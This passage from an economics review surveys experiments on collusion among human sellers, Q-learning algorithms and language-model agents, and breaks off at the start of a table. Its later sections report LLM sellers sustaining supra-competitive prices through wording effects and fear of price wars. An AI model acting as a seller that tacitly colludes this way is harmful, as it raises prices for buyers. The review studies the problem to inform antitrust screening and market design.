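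The table converts their results into prices and the collusion index, on which 0 is competitive profit and 1 is joint-monopoly profit. The monopoly price is 50.5 in every case.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Average price, no chat | Average price, chat | Index, no chat | Index, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.0 | 42.3 | 50.3 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 20.8 | 23.1 | 52.0 | −0.03 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 15.1 | 10.4 | 45.9 | −0.17 | 0.87 |

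Without chat, only pairs of sellers clearly colluded, and even they came within one unit of the joint optimum in just 23 percent of rounds. *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) had earlier reported a similar result. According to Fonseca and colleagues, its two-seller markets showed some tacit coordination, while markets with four or more sellers were at least as competitive as the one-shot equilibrium.

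The four- and six-seller groups apparently failed because they lacked a way to settle on the right output together. The critical discount factor cannot explain their failure. It was 0.53 for two sellers, 0.61 for four and 0.67 for six, and the participants knew that they would play at least 20 rounds and that each later round had a five-in-six chance of being followed by another. Full collusion was therefore sustainable at all three group sizes.

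The messages support this reading. The words most characteristic of each group size included "25" for pairs, "12" for groups of four and "8" for groups of six, which are close to each seller's share of the monopoly output. Participants in groups of six also referred unusually often to individual sellers by their identifying letters, perhaps to reprimand someone who had overproduced.

Chat raised the sellers' combined profit per round by about 168 with two sellers, 841 with four and 1,308 with six. Smaller groups colluded more easily without talking, but larger groups gained more from talking. This could explain why cartels are not especially common in concentrated industries, where firms may have less to gain from an illegal agreement. However, the experiment had no fines or organizing costs, both of which could deter a large group.

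Talking does less to help large groups collude if one cheater can do them a lot of harm. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) ran markets with two, four, six and eight sellers of identical goods. The sellers chose prices instead of quantities, so one seller who undercut the rest left them with nothing. Fonseca and colleagues explain that collusion broke down as the groups grew, even though the sellers could talk, and that groups of intermediate size gained most from talking. A marketplace where agents post prices for interchangeable goods is closer to this design than to one where sellers choose quantities.

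The type of message also affects prices. In an experiment by Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal (2016), which Fonseca and colleagues also describe, open conversation raised prices close to the monopoly level. Non-binding announcements of future prices had only a moderate effect, and only in markets with two sellers. This is modestly reassuring for markets where sellers can publish planned prices but can't communicate privately.

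Students may not behave like the people who run companies. Waichman, Requate and Siang compared students with managers in markets of two and three sellers. They found no difference when participants could talk freely, but when participants could send only preformulated messages, managers restricted output more than students did.

### What sellers learn about their rivals

Visible prices should help sellers collude because they reveal cheating, but they can also encourage sellers to imitate whoever earns the most. When all sellers receive the same price and have the same costs, the one that produces the most earns the most, as long as the price exceeds cost. If the others copy it, total output rises and the price falls.

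Huck, Normann and Oechssler found in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (1999) that markets became more competitive when participants received more information about their rivals' outputs and profits, but less competitive when they knew more about demand and costs. Showing an agent its rivals' profits might therefore lower prices if the agent tends to copy successful rivals, but raise them if it uses the information to detect cheating.

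Communication can reverse the effect that information about rivals' actions has on competition. Gomez-Martinez, Onderstal and Sonnemans (2016), in *Firm-Specific Information and Explicit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, found that information about each rival's actions made markets very competitive when participants could not communicate, but made cartels more stable and markets less competitive when they could. A checklist that scores visible actions and message channels separately would miss this interaction.

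### One algorithm among people

Evidence from human players would carry over poorly to AI agents if replacing one person with a program changed the outcome. Normann and Sternberg (2023) tested this in *Human-Algorithm Interaction* by having an algorithm make one firm's decisions in markets where people made the decisions for the other firms. Prices were significantly higher than in all-human markets when there were three firms, but not significantly different when there were four. Whether participants knew that an algorithm was present made little difference.

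The firm that used the algorithm earned less than its rivals, which benefited from the higher prices but did less to maintain them. A firm that cares how its profits compare with its rivals' may therefore hesitate to adopt such an algorithm, even if doing so would raise profits across the market. Another algorithm could produce different results, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that the type of player matters than it does that software always raises prices.

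### Using the checklist to predict collusion

Merger authorities already use structural features of markets to predict collusion. Before anyone can observe how the remaining firms behave, the authorities have to judge whether a merger will make collusion among those firms more likely, a risk known as coordinated effects.

The 2023 Merger Guidelines from the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission list three primary factors, any one of which can be enough to infer a higher risk of coordination: a highly concentrated market, a past attempt to coordinate, and the loss of a maverick, a firm that has tended to disrupt coordination. Secondary factors include how well firms can observe each other's prices and how quickly they can respond. According to the guidelines, pricing algorithms can make a market more observable.

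The European Commission's 2004 guidelines, which it began to review in 2025, are closer to the theory. Under them, the Commission considers whether firms could reach a common understanding, whether they could detect and deter departures from it, and whether outsiders such as new entrants or customers could undermine the result.

It is hard to tell how accurate these judgments are, because when an authority blocks a merger, nobody learns whether the merged firm and its rivals would have colluded. But the record of known cartels allows a rough check of the American concentration threshold. A market counts as highly concentrated if the squares of all firms' percentage shares add up to more than 1,800, which is true of five equal firms but not of six. Levenstein and Suslow studied 81 international cartels and report that two thirds were in industries that passed this threshold or in which four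 firms held more than 75 percent of the market. The threshold alone would therefore have missed at least a third. But merger authorities also worry about tacit collusion, and the laboratory evidence that having few sellers makes collusion easier is much stronger for sellers who cannot talk.

Attempts to predict cartels by industry have had limited success. Grout and Sonderegger made one such attempt in *Predicting Cartels* (2005), a paper for Britain's Office of Fair Trading. Fonseca and colleagues quote their remark that there was "some element of disconnection" between the predictions and the relevant variables. *Antitrust risk in EU manufacturing* describes an exercise by Ilzkovitz and colleagues (2008) that combined market indicators with enforcement records and singled out basic metals and motor vehicles. Past enforcement is a questionable guide because it can direct attention back to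 industries that authorities have already examined.

Depending on the version, Symeonidis's statistical model correctly classified between 71 and 81 percent of 151 British industries as collusive or competitive, compared with 53 percent if every industry had been called competitive. But he tested the model on the same industries he had used to fit it, which tends to overstate accuracy, and nearly half of them were collusive. If collusion is much rarer, a model of similar quality will produce far more false alarms for each true case.

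This problem lies behind Harrington's pessimism about structural screens, but his own account of detection suggests a reply. *Detecting Cartels* compares screening to triage, which only selects industries for closer scrutiny. Verification then tries to rule out competition as an explanation, and prosecution follows. A screen can therefore be wrong fairly often and still be useful if flagged markets are easy to check. Markets of human firms rarely are, because investigators must reconstruct what managers knew and intended. Checking could be easier in an agent marketplace if the operator can rerun the same agents in a test market.

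## Learning algorithms in theory and in simulated markets

Economists and computer scientists have tested pricing programs, mostly Q-learning agents, in simulated markets for years. In a simulation, the experimenter can inspect each program to see what it would have done in situations that never arose. Researchers still disagree about whether the high prices in these simulations are collusion.

### The founding experiment

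Calvano and colleagues put two identical sellers in the two-seller version of the market that Lee later used. Each seller could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price of 1.47 to just above the monopoly price of 1.93, and it remembered only the two prices from the previous period. After each period it updated one cell of its table:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × highest value in the next situation)

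The learning rate α, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate, was 0.15 in the main experiment, and the discount factor δ was 0.95. The chance of picking a random price fell from 100 percent at the start to 67 percent after 100,000 periods and 2 percent after a million.

The last term in the formula lets a seller learn that a price cut lowers its later profits. If low prices tend to follow price cuts, the table's value for cutting the price falls.

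The collusion index averaged 0.85 over 1,000 runs, and it stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 when Calvano and colleagues varied the learning rate and the amount of experimentation. The sellers settled on the same constant price in only 28 percent of runs. In the rest, they charged different prices, repeated a cycle of prices, or both.

The result became influential because of the forced price cut. With both sellers settled at 1.78, the rival responded to a cut of any size by dropping its price to about 1.54. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods, and the seller that cut first lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit. After a small cut, both sellers lowered their prices even further before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argue that this further drop makes sense as punishment but would be odd if prices were just drifting back to a resting point.

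They then changed one feature at a time:

| Change | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| None (two equal sellers) | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's cost is half the other's | 0.76 |
| One seller's cost is a quarter of the other's | 0.71 |
| Small random shifts in demand | 0.80 |
| Larger random shifts in demand | 0.70 |
| Another seller enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |
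| Discount factor of 0.35 | 0.16 |
| No memory of past prices | Near competitive |

Most of these effects are in the direction that repeated-game theory predicts, but several are weaker than one might expect. In the experiment by Fonseca and colleagues, four human sellers who could not talk did not collude at all, although they chose quantities instead of prices. Part of the decline in collusion with more sellers comes from slower learning, because a third seller expands each algorithm's table from 3,375 cells to about 50,000. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers experiment more, the index rose to nearly 0.75.

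Unequal costs did little to stop the sellers from coordinating. They settled on prices that gave the less efficient seller more than its share of the gain, which kept their joint profit below the maximum. Random entry weakened coordination more, making punishments mild and price cuts often profitable.

Patience mattered, but there was no sharp threshold. In theory, two sellers can sustain the monopoly price if their discount factor is above about 0.4. In the simulations, the index fell gradually as the discount factor fell, starting well above 0.4. At a discount factor of 0.35, the index was barely higher than the 0.12 that can arise just because the 15 available prices don't include the exact competitive price.

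### Punishment or poor exploration?

Sellers that could not remember a price cut, or did not care about future profit, priced almost competitively. This is good evidence that the high prices other sellers learned to set were not simply a mistake. Calvano and colleagues consider this distinction important because they expect firms to quickly drop a program that is bad at maximizing profit.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) are among the critics. In *Artificial Collusion*, they limited the choice to two prices so that they could analyze the possible strategies in full. They found that strategies with no reward or punishment can produce the same pattern after a forced price cut. In their simulations, many high prices were not supported by collusive equilibria, and Q-learning sometimes earned much less than a simple alternative program.

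Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) studied the market with 15 prices again in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers, switched off learning, and reproduced the original pattern. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs.

But prices might have recovered regardless of what the sellers had learned about cheating. Once learning stops, each of the 225 possible price pairs leads to exactly one next pair, so prices must eventually settle or cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of sellers, every starting point led to the same final price or cycle. Calvano and colleagues had found the same property in 92 percent of their runs, and saw it as cooperation that could survive a rival's random experiments.

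Further tests by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are harder to reconcile with punishment. When they forced a seller to raise its price, the rival cut its own in 960 pairs, much as it did after a price cut. They also matched each seller with a scripted rival that would keep its price high until the seller undercut it, then charge the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77 percent of the sellers undercut this rival and triggered the permanent price drop.

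Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated each seller's best possible plan against its partner's fixed strategy, which would have raised the seller's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Calvano and colleagues had estimated that their sellers were giving up only about 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this earlier estimate covers only single departures from the usual price, not plans that keep departing from it. Different training explains part of the gap, since the possible gain fell to 10.4 percent in five pairs trained with the original stopping rule.

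These sellers therefore punish a clumsy price cut enough to make it unprofitable, but a well-planned cut would still be profitable. Prices stay high largely because neither seller ever tries one. Testing the sellers with a forced one-period cut is not enough to establish collusion. The test should also include at least a forced price increase and a calculation of the most profitable deviation available.

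Other work also traces high prices to poor exploration. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated programs that operate batteries. The programs quickly reached seemingly collusive decisions, which Abada and Lambin think could be due to imperfect exploration. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, suggest that more sophisticated algorithms might compete harder. But more experimentation does not always help buyers. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, it tended to raise the index slightly, up to a point. Random trials may teach a seller little about what a lasting change of strategy would earn, especially if its rival is also choosing at random.

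Theory offers some support for both sides. Xu and Zhao (2024) proved that, in a class of symmetric games that includes price competition, only a strict Nash equilibrium, in which each player would lose by changing its action alone, is stochastically stable. Roughly, learners that keep experimenting at a tiny rate spend almost all their time at such an equilibrium in the very long run. On this view, high prices come from unfinished learning, but a real program may never finish learning. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learning sellers lock in high prices once they stop experimenting, and a lower bound on the probability that this happens.

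### High prices without threats

Two learners can keep prices high even if neither has any memory with which to punish the other. To see how, suppose the sellers in the two-seller market can only charge the monopoly price or the competitive price. A seller's profit per period is then:

| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Seller charges 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.22 |

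The low price earns more whatever the rival does. But suppose each seller only keeps a running estimate of what each price earns, and the last time either charged the low price, both did. Each then estimates that the low price earns 0.22. If both now charge the high price and earn 0.34, their estimates give them no reason to switch. A seller that switched alone would earn 0.37, but it can only learn this by trying.

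If one seller tries the low price and switches to it, the other's profit drops to 0.12, and it soon switches too. Both then earn 0.22. Their estimates of the low price's profit fall during the same periods, so they can abandon it together. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2023) calls this kind of link spontaneous coupling. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain that learners with a shared history make correlated errors, which can support high prices without any threat.

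A seller could avoid the error by calculating what the other price would have earned. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compares programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also learn from prices they did not charge. In a simple market, programs that learned only from the price they charged could end up close to the monopoly price, while the others could reach the competitive price. Building some basic economic reasoning into the more limited programs also changed their prices significantly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that the competitive result holds for sellers that ignore future profit. Such sellers have no reason to punish rivals, so the difference in prices must come from what the sellers learn.

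To judge the risk of collusion in advance, an operator would need to know what each program learns from. A description of the program's update rule would be enough, without a theory of its intentions.

### What regret guarantees rule out

Computer scientists often judge a learning program by its regret, which is the extra profit it could have earned by following some other rule if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. External regret compares the program with the best single price charged in every period. Swap regret compares it with the best rule for replacing each price it charged, such as "charge 9 whenever you charged 10, and 5 whenever you charged 6." A no-regret program is one whose average regret per period shrinks toward zero.

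Prices can be high even under the weaker guarantee. Suppose two sellers have no costs and can only charge whole-dollar prices up to $10. Each period, one buyer takes the cheaper offer, and the sellers share the sale equally if they tie. Both sellers switch together among prices of $10, $6 and $4, charging each a third of the time.

| Price both charge | Each seller's profit | Profit from charging $5 instead | Profit from charging $1 less instead |
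|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 | $5 | $9 |
| $6 | $3 | $5 | $5 |
| $4 | $2 | $0 | $3 |
| Average | $3.33 | $3.33 | $5.67 |

A constant price of $5 would earn the sellers no more than they already make, and no other constant price would do better. Their external regret is therefore zero, even though they charge an average of $6.67 for something that costs them nothing. Their swap regret is $2.33 per period, because undercutting each of the three prices by a dollar would have been profitable.

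A program with no swap regret cannot keep doing this. It would replace $10 with $9, and if its rival did the same, it could then gain by replacing $9 with $8. The process stops at $2, where a seller earns $1 from a tie and would earn the same by cutting to $1 and taking the whole sale. Bichler and colleagues cite a general proof that when the cheapest seller takes every customer, two sellers with no swap regret cannot, in the long run, average more than the margin of a single price step each.

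External-regret guarantees allow high prices but do not make them likely. In the example, the sellers have to change prices in step, and the guarantee includes no mechanism that would lead them to do so.

### Seven standard learners in one market

Bichler and colleagues tested which prices standard learning programs reach when the cheaper seller takes every customer. They paired seven programs in every combination, including each with a copy of itself, which gave 28 markets. They ran each market ten times for 10 million periods. Their price index runs from 0 at cost to 1 at the highest allowed price.

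Prices ended at competitive levels in 25 of the 28 markets. The seven programs included PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method that aims to maximize total profit over time, and some programs with only an external-regret guarantee. PPO reached competitive prices in five of its seven markets, so aiming for long-run profit is not enough to produce high prices.

The clearest exception was UCB, a program that adds a bonus for rarely tried prices to each price's average profit so far, then picks the price with the highest total. Two copies of UCB stayed near the ceiling, with an index of 0.93. A likely reason is that UCB uses little or no randomness, so identical copies can keep choosing the same prices. If they always tie, each earns half the sale at every price, and the highest price looks best. UCB against PPO also remained above the competitive range, at 0.25, so pairing identical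 programs cannot fully explain the exception. The remaining exception was PPO against weighted fictitious play, which responds to a forecast based on its rival's recent prices, with a final index of 0.46.

Prices in these markets became competitive sooner when sellers used information about their rival's price. A seller that knows the demand rule and its rival's price can calculate what every other price would have earned. When both sellers did this, prices became competitive within 10,000 periods. When neither did, it took a median of 600,000 periods. Visible prices had the opposite effect from what the theory of repeated games usually predicts, because these programs used them to find better prices rather than to decide whom to punish.

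### Auctions

The effect of auction format on collusion depends on whether bidders start with an agreement. *Collusion and the Choice of Auction* (Robinson, 1985) argues that second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, are easier to rig than first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid.

Suppose two bidders each value an item at $10 and agree that the first should win. In a second-price auction, the first bids $10, the second bids nothing, and the winner pays nothing. Even without a threat of punishment, the second bidder has no reason to break the agreement, because it would have to pay $10 to win. In a first-price auction, the first bidder has to bid low to save money. If it bids $1, the second can take the item for $2 and gain $8, so the agreement needs some further threat to deter the second bidder.

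Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, found the reverse among Q-learning bidders that had no agreement to collude. The bidders often settled on bids well below their values in first-price auctions, but not in second-price auctions. A first-price bidder does best by bidding just one step above its rival, which makes it easier for both to drift back to low bids after experimenting with other bids. First-price auctions became more competitive when the bidders learned after each auction the lowest bid that would have won. They could then work out what other bids would have earned, much as in the comparison by Asker and colleagues.

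The two results are compatible because Robinson considered whether bidders would keep an agreement they had already made, while Banchio and Skrzypacz studied the outcomes bidders reach without one. A platform that can prevent its agents from exchanging messages therefore has less reason to worry about collusion in second-price auctions than one that can't.

This choice is already relevant to API markets. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies markets where AI agents bid for the right to answer each user's prompt. It favors first-price auctions because they are simple, and shows that they lose little efficiency if several agents are almost equally good at the task. This guarantee relies on competition keeping the winning bid high. It covers bidders in a one-shot equilibrium, not learners that meet repeatedly and may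 settle on low bids. The paper also suggests that a platform could enter its own model as a bidder, which would act as a minimum price and should limit what colluding agents could gain.

### Electricity

Electricity markets have several features on the traditional checklist, including few sellers, frequent contact and high barriers to entry. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) simulated four generators on a network with seven locations. Each generator used a neural network to choose how steeply its asking price rose with output. It could see its own output and profit and the price at every location, but not its rivals' bids.

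They trained the generators in 18 settings that combined three levels of demand, three levels of cost differences, and a grid with or without limits on its power lines. Without line limits, prices were only modestly above what they would be if every generator bid its true cost, but with limits they were much higher. In the settings with limits, prices also rose as demand increased and as the generators' costs became more similar.

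A tight grid can raise prices without any collusion, because a generator may be the only one able to supply a particular location. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore picked three suspicious cases with line limits and applied three tests:

- They replaced one generator's strategy with one that maximized its immediate profit, and watched whether the others lowered their bids and later raised them again.
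- They retrained all the generators with little memory and little concern for future profit, to see whether prices or punishments disappeared.
- They let the generators take turns choosing their most profitable immediate bid, to see whether profits first rose and then fell below their earlier level.

The researchers judged that two cases, both with low demand, passed all three tests. In one, two generators did most of the punishing while a third barely changed its bids. The other case, with medium demand, failed all three tests, so the researchers attributed its high prices to ordinary market power.

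High demand went with higher prices but not with better evidence of collusion. The signs of punishment vanished when demand rose from low to medium, with the same grid and the same large cost differences. Ranking electricity markets by price could therefore point investigators toward the wrong ones.

The retraining test is less informative than it looks. Bids did not fall consistently when the generators were retrained to be short-sighted, which suggests that much of the high price came from the grid. The punishments disappeared, but a generator with almost no memory can hardly respond to what a rival did earlier. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou also trained the generators with a method that uses information about all of them. The generators bid separately afterwards, but real competitors would not normally train their software together.

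### Securities trading

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji) found that noise can change how Q-learning traders collude rather than make collusion harder. One would expect it to be harder, because noise keeps traders from telling whether a rival or chance moved the price. The traders in the study have private information about an asset's value, and they earn more as a group if each trades cautiously, because heavy trading reveals what they know and moves the price against them.

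With little noise, the traders can learn to hold back until the price suggests that another trader has traded aggressively, and then to trade aggressively themselves. This resembles the price-trigger strategies of Green and Porter. With a lot of noise, that strategy no longer works, but the traders can still end up too cautious. Aggressive trading sometimes produces a large loss by bad luck. A trader that then rates it as a poor choice rarely tries it again, so it doesn't learn that the loss was due to chance. If all the traders share this learning bias, they all hold back and their profits stay high.

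Investigators who looked for punishment would find it only in the less noisy markets, so adding noise to prices could remove the evidence of collusion without removing the high profits. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports newer research in which informed AI traders could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall.

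### From simulations to real markets

The most obvious obstacle to applying these results is that training takes a long time. In the published version of *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer and colleagues conclude that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to matter to a firm. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that learning is slow, but pointed out that profits start to rise long before it is complete and that firms can train their programs in simulation before using them.

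Programs that learn to collude with one rival collude much less with a new one. When Calvano and colleagues matched sellers that had trained with different partners, the collusion index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then regained much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept learning switched off after rematching, and their index, which uses prices instead of profits, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. New entrants or regular software updates might therefore disrupt this kind of collusion, but only until the programs adapt to each other.

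Training time also affects how the results depend on the number of available prices. With 100 prices instead of 15, Calvano and colleagues still found an index of 0.70. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso allowed only 2 million periods of training, and their price index fell to 0.24. Real sellers can usually set prices to the cent, so a coarse price grid may make coordination look easier than it is. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021) simulated sellers that took turns changing their prices. The sellers could reach a steady collusive price when few prices were available, but increasingly moved through cycles of high prices when there were more.

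In most of these simulations, the sellers also use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same time. Den Boer and colleagues argue that this much coordination would seem to require an explicit agreement. Their objection was strong when each firm had to build its own pricing program, but it is weaker if many firms buy the same one. A more basic problem is that firms may not use these algorithms. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most experimental research concerns Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms widely use it to set prices.

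Demand in the simulations is also simpler than in real markets. Calvano and colleagues varied its features one at a time and left out lasting changes in a single seller's costs or popularity. A seller that becomes more efficient has an honest reason to cut its price, and its rivals may not be able to tell that cut from cheating. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that this could make collusion harder to sustain.

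## Experiments with language-model sellers that cannot talk to each other

Experimenters can vary features of language-model sellers that Q-learners lack, such as the wording of the instructions or the company that made the model. The sellers in this section could influence each other only through the prices they set or the amounts they produced.

### Two sellers and a few lines of instructions

Fish and colleagues put two agents in the two-seller logit market, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. Both agents ran on a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, the only one of five models that consistently found the most profitable price when it was the only seller. Each period, each agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods. It was not told the demand formula or that its rival was a program.

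The researchers gave all agents the same main instruction, to maximize profit in the long run, followed by one of two additions. One addition stressed profit again and included an instruction not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and included a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". The researchers ran 21 markets with each version.

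Prices were above the competitive level with both wordings. Agents with the profit-focused wording earned close to the monopoly profit, and some charged more than the monopoly price. Agents with the reminder about undercutting charged 1.69 on average, and their profits gave a collusion index of about 0.55. Agents with the profit-focused wording already knew that a lower price would sell more, and said so all 20 times the researchers asked. The wording seems to have changed what the agents focused on, which would make it hard for a regulator to list forbidden phrases.

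Prices also stayed above competitive levels when demand fluctuated, when one seller had a better product, and when the two sellers had different instructions. In the last case, the seller with the more profit-focused instructions charged more than its rival and earned less.

The August 2026 version of the paper repeats the profit-focused treatment with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than GPT-4, set to reason at length. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit corresponds to an index of 0.43. GPT-5.2 therefore colluded less successfully than GPT-4, but its prices were still well above the competitive level.

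Fish and colleagues found a similar effect of wording in first-price auctions with two bidders who valued the item equally. Bidders reminded that lower bids mean higher profits earned an average profit of 11.5 percent of the item's value per auction, while those reminded that higher bids win more often earned 0.6 percent. Two perfectly colluding bidders would each have earned almost 50 percent by bidding next to nothing and winning half the time. After each auction, the bidders learned the lowest bid that would have won. This feedback had made Q-learning bidders more competitive, but it did not stop the language models from bidding low.

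### Fear of price wars

The agents' notes suggest that one reason they kept prices high was to avoid a price war. Of the 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. But such sentences were rare, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

To test whether the worry affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the markets to an early period. They replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the price by an average of 0.039, or about 9 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. The researchers erased the other notes in both tests, so the erasure alone cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.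 Sentences about price wars had a smaller effect on agents with the profit-focused wording, perhaps because these agents were already cautious.

The agents' actual reactions to price cuts were mild. With the profit-focused wording, an agent whose rival had charged 0.10 less in the previous period lowered its own price by about 0.01 on average. With the other wording, it lowered its price by only about 0.002. If both sellers charge the monopoly price and one drops to 1.66 for a single period, the most profitable cut, it gains 0.074 in that period. The average reaction with the profit-focused wording would cost it only about 0.026 afterwards. The cut would therefore be profitable unless agents respond much more strongly to a large cut than to the ordinary price changes behind these averages, so the agents may have been avoiding price wars that their rivals would not have fought.

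If fear of future losses keeps prices high, telling agents to care less about the future should lower prices. Fish and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to the undercutting prompt saying that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price remained 1.69, and the agents' plans were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars. The added sentence may have drawn the agents' attention to the future, even though it told them to give the future less weight.

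### Patience and access to data

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, gave each agent a numerical discount factor instead of a general remark about the future. They first used a simple model with two sellers to predict the effects of unequal patience and unequal data. Each seller can charge either a collusive price or the competitive price, and both charge the competitive price forever once a price cut is detected.

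If each seller always sees the other's price, the critical discount factor is again (D − C)/(D − P), where C is the profit from colluding, P the profit during the punishment and D now the profit from dropping alone to the competitive price. Both sellers must reach it, so the less patient one decides the outcome. To represent unequal data, the model gives each seller a probability ρ of noticing a cut by its rival. Seller i keeps colluding only if

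δ_i ≥ (D − C) / [(D − C) + ρ_j (C − P)]

where ρ_j is the probability that the other seller, j, notices. Poor data therefore make a seller easier to cheat, and the temptation falls on its better-informed rival. In the two-seller logit market, with prices of 1.93 and 1.47, the critical discount factor is 0.21 if the rival always notices a cut, 0.35 if it notices half of them and 0.73 if it notices one in ten. These thresholds are lower than they would be if a cheater could choose its best price, because here it must drop all the way to 1.47.

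Keppo and colleagues then ran experiments with an open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They ran ten markets for each pairing and stopped each one when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 consecutive periods, or after 1,000 periods.

| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price of 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient (discount factor 0.95) | 1.80 | 22% |
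| Both short-sighted (discount factor 0) | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but one cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, one on a 14-billion-parameter model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51* | 2% |
| Language model and Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58* | 8% |

*These markets never settled, so the figure is the average of the lowest price in the last period.

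An explicit discount factor clearly affected prices, since two short-sighted sellers priced competitively. The result for a short-sighted seller paired with a patient one is harder to interpret, because the model predicts that collusion will fail completely, but prices were 10 percent above the competitive level.

Ordinary price leadership could explain most of the gap. If the short-sighted seller always picks the price that maximizes its immediate profit, it raises its price part of the way when its rival does. Under the logit formula, the patient seller then earns the most by charging about 1.65, and the short-sighted seller's best reply is about 1.55, without either needing to threaten the other. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent settled at 1.65 and the short-sighted one at 1.60.

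Unequal data led to a similar outcome. In the run described, the seller that could not see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60. The informed seller tried 1.65, saw no response and eventually settled at 1.55. The better-informed seller undercut its rival, as the model predicts, but weak deterrence is probably not why prices fell so far. With a discount factor of 0.95, the formula allows collusion at the monopoly price even if the uninformed seller notices only 2 percent of price cuts, and this seller could have noticed many of them from its own sales. A more likely reason is that the uninformed seller could not recognize its rival's higher price as an invitation to follow.

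Keppo and colleagues repeated these tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five markets per setting, and interpreted the results as the same pattern with more extreme prices. Two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average. The average fell to 2.00 when one seller was short-sighted and to 2.09 when one had less data. All three averages are above the monopoly price. If both sellers charged the average price, the collusion index would be only 0.14 for two patient sellers, compared with 0.96 for unequal patience and 0.83 for unequal data. Differences between the sellers therefore brought prices down toward the monopoly level, which made buyers better off but also raised the sellers' profits.

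Telling two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion had a much larger effect. Their average price fell to 1.04, well below the competitive price and barely above cost. A firm would have little reason to give this instruction voluntarily if it would lose ordinary competitive profits as well as collusive ones.

### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues report prices 36 percent above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. All three percentages use the competitive price with two sellers, 1.47, as the benchmark. But the competitive price falls as sellers join the market, while the monopoly price rises, so the table recalculates the results using each market's own benchmarks. The price index places the average price on a scale from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price.

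| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above 1.47 | Above own competitive price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 |

The five-seller markets were less competitive than they look in the original figures. Because their prices never settled, 1.51 is the average of the lowest price in the last period. The other sellers charged at least as much, so the average across all sellers was probably more than 15 percent above the competitive price.

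Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price, although this may be partly luck, because that price was 2.00, a round number that agents might choose anyway. Collusion was weaker with four and five sellers than with two, but it was strongest with three, so the number of sellers alone did not reliably predict it. The number of sellers had a clearer effect on how long prices took to settle, which averaged 195 periods with two sellers, 208 with three and 542 with four.

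Without talking, language models may settle on a common price more easily than people do, because identical copies of a model tend to make similar choices. Experiments that give the sellers different models can help test this.

### Which models share the market

Lee tested 11 combinations of models in the four-seller market. Four used a single model, six had two sellers on each of two models, and one had a seller on each of the four models. Each combination ran in 20 markets for 200 periods. Lee used the cheapest models that Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI offered, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, so the results may not hold for stronger models or for the same models with more reasoning.

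| Models | Collusion index | Average price | Markets that settled, out of 20 |
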